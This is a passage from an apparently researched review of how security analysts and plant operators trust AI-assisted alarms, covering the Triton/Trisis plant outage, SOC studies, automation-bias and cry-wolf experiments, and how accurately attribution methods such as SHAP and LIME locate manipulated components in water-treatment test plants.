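The best-known case of an attack reportedly mistaken for a fault happened at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The attackers used malware, now called Triton or Trisis, that let them take over the plant's automatic safety systems, which Giles (2019) describes in *MIT Technology Review* as the last line of defence against life-threatening accidents. The plant had outages in June and August. That December, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warned other companies about the shutdown and the malware, which targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers.

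The account of the June mistake comes from a January 2019 conference talk by Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who responded to the August outage. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) quotes him as saying that the scope of the June investigation "was insufficient" and that it was a "missed opportunity" to identify the attackers. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports from the same conference that Schneider Electric had mistaken the early signs for a pure equipment failure.

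Gutmanis witnessed the August response first-hand, but his account of June is a reconstruction. His account of June is good evidence that investigators missed the attack the first time, but weaker evidence of what they checked or how confident they were. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* focuses on Schneider Electric and its client, and mostly covers August. The malware tried to reprogram a safety controller, which detected an anomaly and shut the plant down.

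None of these accounts involves an AI detector, and in August the automatic shutdown worked. The mistake in June was a misdiagnosis, which affected the decision to restart. A stopped plant is safe for the moment, so staff can easily assume the alarm has been dealt with, but before restarting they need to know whether the cause is gone. Replacing a part fixes a fault, but if an intruder caused the outage, they would still be there when production resumed.

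### How SOC analysts decide, and what they would delegate

An analyst in a SOC follows similar steps with different evidence. The context comes from a database that lists what each machine is for, and the second source is usually another log or an outside service that rates suspicious addresses. The analyst can rarely inspect anything physical. SOCs also have far more alarms to handle, but many of their responses are easier to undo.

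A few years ago, research on these decisions was mostly about false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, who confirmed that false alarms were very common. The 99% figure reflects practitioners' perceptions rather than a measured rate. However, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2019 in which practitioners did not consider false alarms their main problem.

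Thurner and colleagues examined how large language models are changing work in SOCs. They interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief security officers, and three "red teamers", who test defences by imitating attackers. Most were from Western Europe, and all had used language models. The study covered SOCs in general, not only those that protect critical infrastructure. Participants listed possible uses for the models, rated them, and drew their ideal workflow.

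| Task | Participants' views on using a language model |
|---|---|
| Writing incident reports | Useful and feasible, and in production at one participant's SOC |
| Summarising news about threats | Helpful, according to almost all participants |
| Writing searches for security logs | Valued by many, though general chatbots often made mistakes |
| Assessing and ranking alarms | Feasible, but most wanted assistance rather than automation |
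| Detecting anomalies in raw logs | Imaginable for about half, but too unpredictable and demanding too much computing power |

Participants were most willing to delegate language tasks and least willing to delegate the decision about whether an attack was under way. A common reason was that the model lacked information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups that any employee would have recognised, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft.

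The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and language models improved greatly during and after that period, so participants' views about what models cannot do may already be out of date. Some participants, for example, called deciphering deliberately obscured malware an "unsolvable problem" for a language model. The complaint about backups may last longer, because even a very capable model needs someone to give it the backup schedule. Thurner and colleagues also expect organisational problems to outlast the limits of current models.

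In almost all interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk, above hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They feared that an analyst would accept a wrong answer and miss an attack. A few admitted that they themselves did not always check a model's output. Most blamed human factors. In their experience or expectation, less knowledgeable analysts trust suggestions more readily, and constant use weakens analysts' ability to check answers independently. Uneventful weeks, time pressure and exhaustion all make it more tempting to skip the review, and a wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation. Analysts may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

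The ranking calls for some caution because the interviewers chose the five risks that participants rated, including over-reliance. Discussing over-reliance at length may have made it seem more important. However, participants raised many concerns before they saw the list.

A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, so that fewer attacks are missed, and to leave the final check to people. This makes sense if people have time to do it. In an understaffed SOC, it could recreate the overload that Alahmadi and colleagues described, and tired analysts would again be tempted to accept the model's answer without checking it.

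Participants disagreed about automating responses to alarms. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The chief security officers argued that the number of alarms made automation essential. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to assess "impossible traveler" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Participants may have disagreed partly because they had different examples in mind, since locking an office account is mild and reversible, whereas another participant worried about a model that isolates a critical server.

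### What analysts do in practice

Interviews are good for learning why people distrust a tool, what they consider feasible, and which problems a designer has overlooked, but they cannot measure how often analysts decide correctly. People may describe their checks as more thorough than they are, and those who volunteer for a study on language models are probably more interested in such models than their colleagues are. With 18 or 25 participants, even a view that most of them share may not be typical of the profession.

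Analysts may also be unable to explain how they reach a decision, although they often have to defend it. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes Singh's research on how practitioners judge whether an AI finding is convincing enough to act on and to defend later. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether analysts could justify their decisions. In April 2025, 12 analysts reviewed six past cases from their own SOC, which monitors both IT and industrial controllers. They had 30 minutes to classify each case as a real or false alarm and explain why, using their normal tools, which did not include AI.

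The analysts classified cases correctly 60 times out of 72 (83%), but also explained them correctly only 22 times (31%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who dismissed all six would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24.

The analysts' explanations depended heavily on context. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, using information such as the scanner's entry in the asset database. Eleven recognised harmless traffic from software developers, but only one could explain it, and some said it simply felt normal. Many complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database. The best performers compared several sources. Neither experience nor confidence was reliably associated with good explanations. These results come from one SOC, and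 the time limit may have shortened the answers. Even so, analysts' descriptions of how they decide may not accurately reflect what they do.

Two recent projects observed analysts as they used AI on real work. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two researchers in a multinational company's security team for six months. The researchers and staff built language-model tools for finding the root causes of incidents, locating machines on the network and writing searches. They report that analysts moved from initial scepticism to sustained use as the researchers adapted the tools to their work. The same researchers built the tools and studied their adoption, and the staff had unusual influence over the design, so analysts might be less receptive to an off-the-shelf product.

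*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures from the SOC of a large university. Two researchers worked there as analysts during a 14-month study and developed an AI "companion". It collects evidence about an alarm from logs, threat databases and device records, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, and an analyst makes the final decision. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 cases.

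In roughly the first four weeks, analysts used the companion on only three of the cases studied. It presented its evidence as text, and they could not tell a real search result from an invented one without repeating the search. The other 105 cases came after the researchers added automatic screenshots of the original sources. This before-and-after comparison is informal, but it is consistent with what the analysts told the researchers, who had seen them attach such screenshots to their own reports.

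Analysts reused some or all of the companion's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They often accepted the evidence but made their own judgement. The companion labelled 40 cases uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looks suspicious on its own but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common such tunnels were on that network, which the companion had no data on.

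Most of the analysts' corrections made a case less serious. They raised the companion's verdict only twice, both times from uncertain to malicious, and accepted all 38 of its harmless verdicts. Those 38 verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently re-examined the cases, so some could have been missed attacks.

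## Why do people trust automated judgements too much or too little?

Analysts may agree with an AI system because it is right or because they have stopped checking. Case records like those from the university SOC can't be used to tell which, because they don't include what the analysts would have decided alone. To find out, researchers run experiments in which they plant errors in an automated aid and compare people who see its output with people who don't. Most participants have been students or pilots, but a few recent experiments recruited security professionals or simulated a control room.

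### What trust is based on

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust in people and machines, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted the automated navigation too much and did not intervene when it failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

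According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is how well the automation has worked so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for and whether people are using it that way. At the water works, an operator may remember the chlorine detector's past alarms (performance), know that it learned from last summer's readings (process), and know that the supplier designed it to find worn pumps rather than intruders (purpose). Trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

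Because attacks are rare, an operator may see false alarms every week but retire without ever seeing the detector catch or miss an attack. Such an operator knows a lot about how often the detector raises false alarms and almost nothing about how often it misses attacks.

Lee and See also distinguish calibration from two other qualities of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's ability changes. Specificity is whether the person trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole. An operator might trust a detector about the right amount overall, but trust its flow alarms too much and its chlorine alarms too little.

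### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is staying at ease while the system is silent, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name.

In theory, compliance with alarms and reliance on silence should be independent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), explain that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that are harmless. False alarms lower the first value and misses lower the second. In the earlier plant example, an operator with calibrated trust would doubt almost every alarm but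 still relax when the detector was silent.

People do not keep compliance and reliance fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while also watching a hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key whenever it left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other groups heard a spoken alert, which was perfect for one group, gave 32 false alarms for another, and missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range readings for the third. They knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

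Students responded to a true alert in 0.41 seconds on average with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid. They took 1.69 seconds with the aid prone to false alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first. False alarms therefore reduced compliance with alerts while misses did not, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Misses instead made students less willing to rely on the aid's silence, so they kept watching the gauge and their tracking got worse.

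The false alarms had the same side effect, which the theory does not predict. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They watched the gauge anyway, and their tracking was at least as poor as that of students whose aid missed most failures. On average, both groups with faulty aids did worse than students with no aid.

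Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of error. In a simplified version of luggage screening, sixty students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" before searching each blurred image for the digit 3. In two of the groups, 90% of green cues were correct. Students in these groups relied on the green cue if 95% of red cues were correct, but ignored it if only 75% were. In the other two groups, whether 75% or 95% of green cues were correct had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red cue.

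One explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses, but the asymmetry remained when Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally visible. They showed students a cue on every trial and told them afterwards whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as anything shakes their trust. The students also trusted the cues too little. In every group, they would have done better by copying the cue than they did by combining it with their own judgement.

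Neither experiment involved analysts or control-room operators. Dixon and colleagues describe a similar pattern, with weaker statistical evidence, in earlier work where pilots flew simulated drone missions. If the pattern holds in a control room, a detector with many false alarms would make operators respond more slowly and watch the raw readings more closely. Watching more closely would take attention from their other work, but they could catch an attack that the detector missed.

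### The cry-wolf effect

After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding. Layman and Roden (2023) tested this effect with security alarms in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. Their participants came from computing mailing lists, a university's IT security office and two computer security courses, so they resembled new tier 1 analysts more than experienced ones.

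Each participant decided which of 50 "impossible traveler" alarms to escalate, with a written guide to help. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, while 86% were false for the other 26, leaving seven real ones. Nobody told participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were correct.

| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alarms that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
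| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all alarms judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% would have happened even if participants' judgement had stayed the same. Someone who escalates 83% of real alarms and 21% of false ones would score 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. Participants' slower work is better evidence that false alarms affected them. The second group escalated a smaller average share of real alarms (69% against 78%), but the experiment did not clearly show that they missed more attacks. A larger one might have confirmed a difference.

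The cry-wolf effect in this test therefore made people slower to respond but did not make them ignore alarms. One participant who received mostly false alarms described escalating many doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. Similarly, the students tested by Dixon and colleagues were slower but still responded to 93% of true alerts. In both experiments, people had the information they needed to check an alarm.

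Without such information, people behave differently. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which participants who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on roughly that share of alarms, while others obeyed or ignored all of them. If every alarm looks the same, the best response under the cost rule from the plant example is also to act on all of them or none, so an extreme response is a mistake only if it is the wrong extreme.

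### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is giving the system's output too much weight relative to other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how automation bias leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem that the system did not flag.

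Even diligent people can show automation complacency and automation bias. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineering, summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces both to the way people divide their attention. Checking a machine's output is a bounded task with visible progress, whereas looking for what it left out has no obvious end. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that engineers who review an AI system's analysis spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking its output and the rest looking for omissions.

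The best test on security professionals comes from Microsoft, which sells the product tested. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 analysts to sort 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second, of 56, saw the AI's verdict on each email and a short reason for it. A third saw the emails in an order set by the AI but did not know AI was involved.

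The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. Each queue contained one malicious email that the AI labelled safe and one harmless email that it labelled malicious, each with a plausible but false explanation. The table gives the share of analysts' judgements that matched the AI's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures indicate how often analysts would have reached the same answer alone.

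| The AI's verdict | Control group | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Safe", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Safe", wrong | 17% | 46% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. The "safe" verdicts had a large effect, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who judged the same kind of email on their own. If the trial's results apply to the university SOC, its analysts' perfect agreement with harmless verdicts is more suspect than their disagreements about the other verdicts.

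Following the "safe" verdicts was nevertheless reasonable in this trial. Bono had correctly told the analysts that 95% of these verdicts were right. Compared with the control group, analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer harmless emails per queue and missed about 0.3 more attacks. That trade-off is worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a wrongly flagged email. The trial's bonus scheme weighted a missed attack four times as heavily as a wrongly flagged email. For an email that could give an intruder a route to a dosing pump, the true ratio might be in the thousands.

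Bono concludes instead that the product can close emails marked "safe" without showing them to anyone, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. But analysts who had not seen the verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the AI called safe, so human review was useful when the AI's answer had not influenced it. The estimate is fairly rough because each analyst saw only one such email. The control group also worked through its emails in random order, while the other analysts saw those marked "malicious" first, which may account for part of the difference.

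The evidence that people become complacent and check less is weaker. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. They spent 24% less time on harmless ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment, outside security, in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If SOC software lets analysts accept a verdict with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, the software could encourage over-reliance.

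### Rare attacks are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

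Habit may be part of the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that after hundreds of empty images, people answer "nothing there" faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible, and researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the same effect in email security. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each person received only three. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox, because automation that removes most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer and therefore easier to miss. A better filter still leaves fewer attacks in total, but people catch a smaller share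 of them than tests with frequent attacks would suggest.

This seems to conflict with Layman and Roden's result, since their participants escalated real alarms about equally often at both rates. The most likely reason, which Layman and Roden also suggest, is that their real alarms were not rare enough. In their harder condition, 14% of alarms were real. Bono's trial used a higher rate of 20%. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, a hundred times rarer than in Sawyer and Hancock's hardest condition. At that rate, a participant would have to judge about 10,000 alerts to see one attack, so an ordinary laboratory experiment can't reproduce it. None of these experiments used a control room or a SOC's own alarm queue.

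### First impressions

How someone's trust develops may depend on what the system does first. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants sort a series of alerts in a simulated SOC with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The software recorded their decisions and response times, and participants explained their reasoning as they worked.

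Malamas and Koutras describe two common patterns. After a run of correct recommendations, some participants began accepting them almost automatically, deciding faster and disagreeing less often. Others met a misleading recommendation early on and stayed sceptical, continuing to check by hand and overrule the system even after it improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, whatever the quality of the alert.

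The account is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants, the size of any effect or a statistical test. Not all participants were professional analysts, and mistakes in the simulation had no real consequences. Malamas and Koutras also describe every participant as seeing the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who met an early error with people who didn't. If the order was identical, the groups presumably differed in whether they noticed the error, and people who notice errors may be more sceptical to begin with. In that case, their existing scepticism, rather than the early error, would explain the lasting distrust.

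In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an aid became more reliable for one group of participants and less reliable for the other. The aid's initial reliability affected participants' trust, but their trust did not follow the later changes, even though they received immediate feedback. Their performance did follow the aid's reliability, so a person's stated trust may be a poor guide to how well they are working with the system at that moment.

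Early errors may affect trust so strongly because people expect machines to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes this as a "perfect automation" schema, in which one visible mistake counts for more than many correct answers. The schema can lead people to underestimate a useful aid. A detector at a water works often makes the most errors in its first weeks, because engineers have not yet tuned it to the plant. If the owner shows operators every early alarm, they may still distrust the detector after it has been tuned.

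### Loss of manual skill

People who no longer do a task by hand may become worse at it. This would matter most when the automation fails or an intruder disables it, and an operator has to dose chlorine manually, for example. CISA and its partners warn of this risk in operational technology. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, cites aviation, where autopilots made flying much safer but pilots who depended on them gradually lost manual skill and awareness of the situation.

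Of the effects discussed here, loss of skill has the weakest evidence for security work. The surgical commentary reports no experiment, and an hour-long test like Layman and Roden's is far too short to detect such a loss. Researchers would have to measure how well operators run the plant by hand, or how well analysts investigate without AI, then test them again months later and compare them with a group that had kept practising.

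A related problem can arise even when operators keep their skills. Amazu and colleagues note that operators who mostly watch an automated process suddenly become essential when it fails. An operator may remember how to control the dosing pump but not know what state the plant is in.

### Expertise, workload and time pressure

Experience with automation can increase reliance on it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who use automation every day, relied on it more than students did. Knowledge of the task seems to have the opposite effect. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the other nine used online crowdworkers, who are paid per task and had little reason to check the AI's advice.

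Automated judgements can mislead experts too. Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar job for performance pay, yet wrong "safe" verdicts misled many of them. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Years of service may also be a poor measure of the relevant skill. In Bono's trial, analysts with no more than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than longer-serving analysts, probably because junior staff spend more time on phishing. Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions about alarms more than general expertise did.

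Studies disagree about whether people rely on AI more when a task is hard. The 2025 review suggests that they do, for example when predicting whether an offender will reoffend. But in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that participants in a simulated ship-navigation task followed an imperfect aid less often on harder problems. The aid was also less reliable on those problems, so participants may have noticed this and sensibly relied on it less. Nobody can make that adjustment when a forecast's outcome won't be known for years. Most security alarms fall between these two cases, because an analyst can check some verdicts within minutes but may never learn that a dismissed alarm was real.

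Workload can make people trust automation too much or too little. Someone with several tasks may accept a flawed aid's answers to save attention for the other tasks, or may waste attention checking an aid they distrust, as the students in Dixon and colleagues' study did. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues compared participants who received every alarm with participants whose alarm system put the important ones first. The ranking made little difference in the two scenarios with few alarms. During the alarm flood, participants with ranked alarms made fewer errors but adjusted the cooling system less accurately. The result is better evidence of how the participants, mostly students, coped with overload than of trust in AI during an attack.

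Time pressure has the least direct evidence. Practitioners name it as a cause of over-reliance, and people plausibly skip checks when they are in a hurry. But Bono rewarded speed in every group, and Malamas and Koutras did not compare hurried participants with unhurried ones, so neither can separate the effect of haste from that of the AI. An experiment could separate them by giving professional analysts the same wrong verdicts under different deadlines.

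## What can an explanation of an alarm show, and how accurate is it?

In Microsoft's phishing trial, each wrong verdict came with a plausible but false reason, so the analysts could not judge an explanation by whether it made sense. An explanation can be right or wrong in two separate ways. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and diagnostically accurate if it identifies what went wrong in the plant or network. A faithful explanation can still lead an operator to check the wrong pump if the detector reacted to a side effect of the attack.

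### Five kinds of explanation

| Kind | How software produces it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected against actual readings | It shows the detector's prediction beside each real reading | How far is each reading from what the detector expected? |
| Attribution | It scores each reading by its contribution to the alarm | Which readings raised the alarm? |
| Counterfactual | It changes readings until the alarm disappears | What would have had to differ for there to be no alarm? |
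| Similar past cases | It searches the records for the closest matches | What was happening when the plant last looked like this? |
| Written rationale | A language model writes a reason | What is the argument for this verdict? |

Expected and actual readings are the easiest to show, since many detectors already predict each reading to find anomalies. The operator still has to work out what the differences mean, and with 50 sensors there may be many.

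A counterfactual explanation is meant to give the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. A counterfactual for the chlorine alarm might be that the detector would have stayed silent if the dosing pump had run 10% slower. Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) note in *From Graphs to Gradients* that classical methods commonly assume the readings are independent. Such a method might produce a counterfactual in which the pump slows but the chemical flow stays the same, which is physically impossible in a healthy plant. A counterfactual also describes only the detector's calculation. To find out whether a second chlorine sensor would have prevented the overdose, engineers need a model of cause and effect in the plant.

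The usefulness of similar past cases depends on the records, and a waterworks with no recorded attacks can retrieve only faults and normal operation. The closest match may also mislead, because attacks can look like normal operation. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that normal and anomalous periods overlapped considerably in recordings from the SWaT test plant.

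### An attribution worked by hand

The simplest attribution uses only the detector's own prediction errors. Suppose a detector predicts four readings from recent ones. Each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its normal average, so that flow and chlorine can be compared. The detector squares the difference between each prediction and the actual reading, which gives large errors more weight, and raises an alarm when the four squared errors average more than 2.

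First, an attacker makes the chlorine sensor read far too low:

| Reading | Predicted | Actual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 0.1 | −2.9 | 9.00 |
| Dosing pump speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Chemical flow | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Water flow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The average is about 2.3, so the alarm sounds. Chlorine accounts for 98% of the total error, and the software correctly identifies it as the source.

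A more careful attacker holds the chlorine reading just one standard deviation too low. On its own, that error is too small to set off the alarm. The controller responds to the low reading by speeding up the dosing pump, and because the false reading never recovers, the pump keeps getting faster. Some minutes later the detector compares these values:

| Reading | Predicted | Actual | Squared error |
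|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.16 |
| Dosing pump speed | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| Chemical flow | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.25 |
| Water flow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The average is now about 2.6. The software ranks chemical flow first, with 60% of the error, and chlorine third, with less than 2%. The flow meter and the pump are both working properly, and only the chlorine reading is false. It looks almost normal because the detector bases its predictions on recent readings and now predicts a low chlorine value.

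A counterfactual would be wrong in the same way. Setting the chemical flow to its predicted value would lower the average to about 1.0 and cancel the alarm, while doing the same for chlorine would leave the average at about 2.6. Both explanations are faithful to the detector but don't show the operator which sensor to distrust.

The same thing happens in recorded attacks. In one SWaT attack that Fung and colleagues describe, the attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the plant shut down part of its filtration. One detector took more than 100 seconds to raise an alarm, and by then many other readings had drifted. In an attack analysed in *GCAD* (2025), the most affected sensor was in a treatment stage downstream of the components the attackers had manipulated.

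### What LIME and SHAP calculate

LIME and SHAP are two widely used attribution methods. Both treat the detector as a black box, varying its input many times and recording how the output changes.

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the readings and runs the detector on each. It then fits a formula that approximates the detector's output as a weighted sum of the readings. The weights are the attribution scores. LIME relies on this linear formula being a good approximation for small changes, which may not be true near a sudden switch, such as a valve closing.

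SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the anomaly score is 1 when pump speed and chemical flow both have typical values. It is 3 if only the pump speed takes its actual value, 4 if only the flow does, and 10 if both do. Introducing the pump speed first raises the score by 2, and introducing it second raises it by 6, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The flow adds 3 or 7, so its value is 5. The two values add up to 9, the rise from 1 to 10. SWaT has 51 sensors and devices, which gives more than two quadrillion combinations, so in practice SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample of them.

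Common versions of SHAP treat readings as independent, so they replace one without adjusting the others. In the example, this means running the detector on a fast pump with an ordinary chemical flow. No such state appeared in the detector's training data, so its output there may be meaningless. LIME's random changes can create the same problem. Neither method has information about which component controls which, so a high score is not evidence of a cause.

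### How often attribution finds the right component

Early results looked promising but came from very few attacks. According to Fung and colleagues, researchers in one study traced eight of ten SWaT attacks using a few of the readings with the highest error, and those in another examined only two. Fung and colleagues' own larger study, published in February 2024, used 47 attacks on SWaT and WADI, a water-distribution test facility, in which the attackers manipulated 67 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves that act on the process). The researchers added 89 manipulations in a simulated chemical plant.

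The study trained five detectors. Two were statistical: an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading from its own past, and PASAD, which measures how far each reading departs from its usual pattern. The other three were neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that learn from all the readings together.

Four of the eight attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, a related method for security called LEMNA, and a counterfactual method. The other four were gradient methods, which measure how steeply a network's output changes as each input changes. These were saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients. Gradient methods do not suit every detector. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that University of Bristol researchers could use integrated gradients on only one of their two detectors because the other was probabilistic.

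Fung and colleagues first tested the simple ranking by squared error, or by PASAD's equivalent score, at the moment of the first alarm. The table covers only the manipulations each detector caught.

| Detector | Manipulated component ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| CNN | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 30% | 63% | 72% |
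| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even with the best detector, the top-ranked component was the wrong one in about six out of ten cases. The statistical detectors probably did worse because they model each reading separately, so every component that responds to the attack looks suspicious.

The more elaborate methods did no better at that moment. With the neural networks, error ranking placed the manipulated component in the top 14% to 19% of the list on average. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps, the best three of the eight methods in a preliminary test, placed it in the top 19% to 26%. In a plant with 51 components, 19% of the way down the list is about tenth place.

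Much of the difficulty came from the timing of the alarms. The neural networks used the last 50 readings, so when an alarm came soon after the attack began, most of that data was still normal. When an alarm came late, the attack's side effects had spread through the plant. On average, SHAP ranked the manipulated component in the top 7% to 11% when the alarm came 50 to 99 seconds after the attack began, compared with the top 21% to 28% for earlier alarms and 18% to 22% for later ones. Only about one in ten of the neural networks' detections came between 50 and 99 seconds.

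The researchers then supplied data that began exactly when the attack did, and LEMNA's average position improved from the top 24–25% to the top 8–11%. During an attack, an operator cannot know when it started, but an engineer can later try several starting times on the plant's stored readings. With this timing, SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps worked about as well on attacks the detector had missed as on those it had caught, so they may help an investigation even when there was no alarm.

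Large manipulations were also easier to trace than small ones. With the ideal timing, error ranking worked better for sensors than for actuators, while the three other methods worked best for actuators with a continuous range, such as a valve that can be partly open. On average, those three methods ranked such actuators in the top 3% to 6%, but they ranked components with only two settings, such as on and off, in the top 25% to 33%. They probably did worse on these because they treat the two settings as points on a continuous scale.

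Since different methods failed on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined error ranking, saliency maps and LEMNA, giving the last two more weight for actuators. The combination did better on average than any single method. With the CNN, it worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so an operator who can wait half a minute may get a better list.

A list can help even if the right component isn't at the top. Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate hypothetical lists on a five-point scale. A list of ten components that left out the manipulated one in 5% of attacks scored 4.3, but one that left it out in 40% scored 1.6. In the main test, error ranking with the LSTM left the manipulated component out of the top ten in 34% of cases, which is much closer to the rate for the low-scoring list. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether such lists improve decisions.

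### Methods that model how components interact

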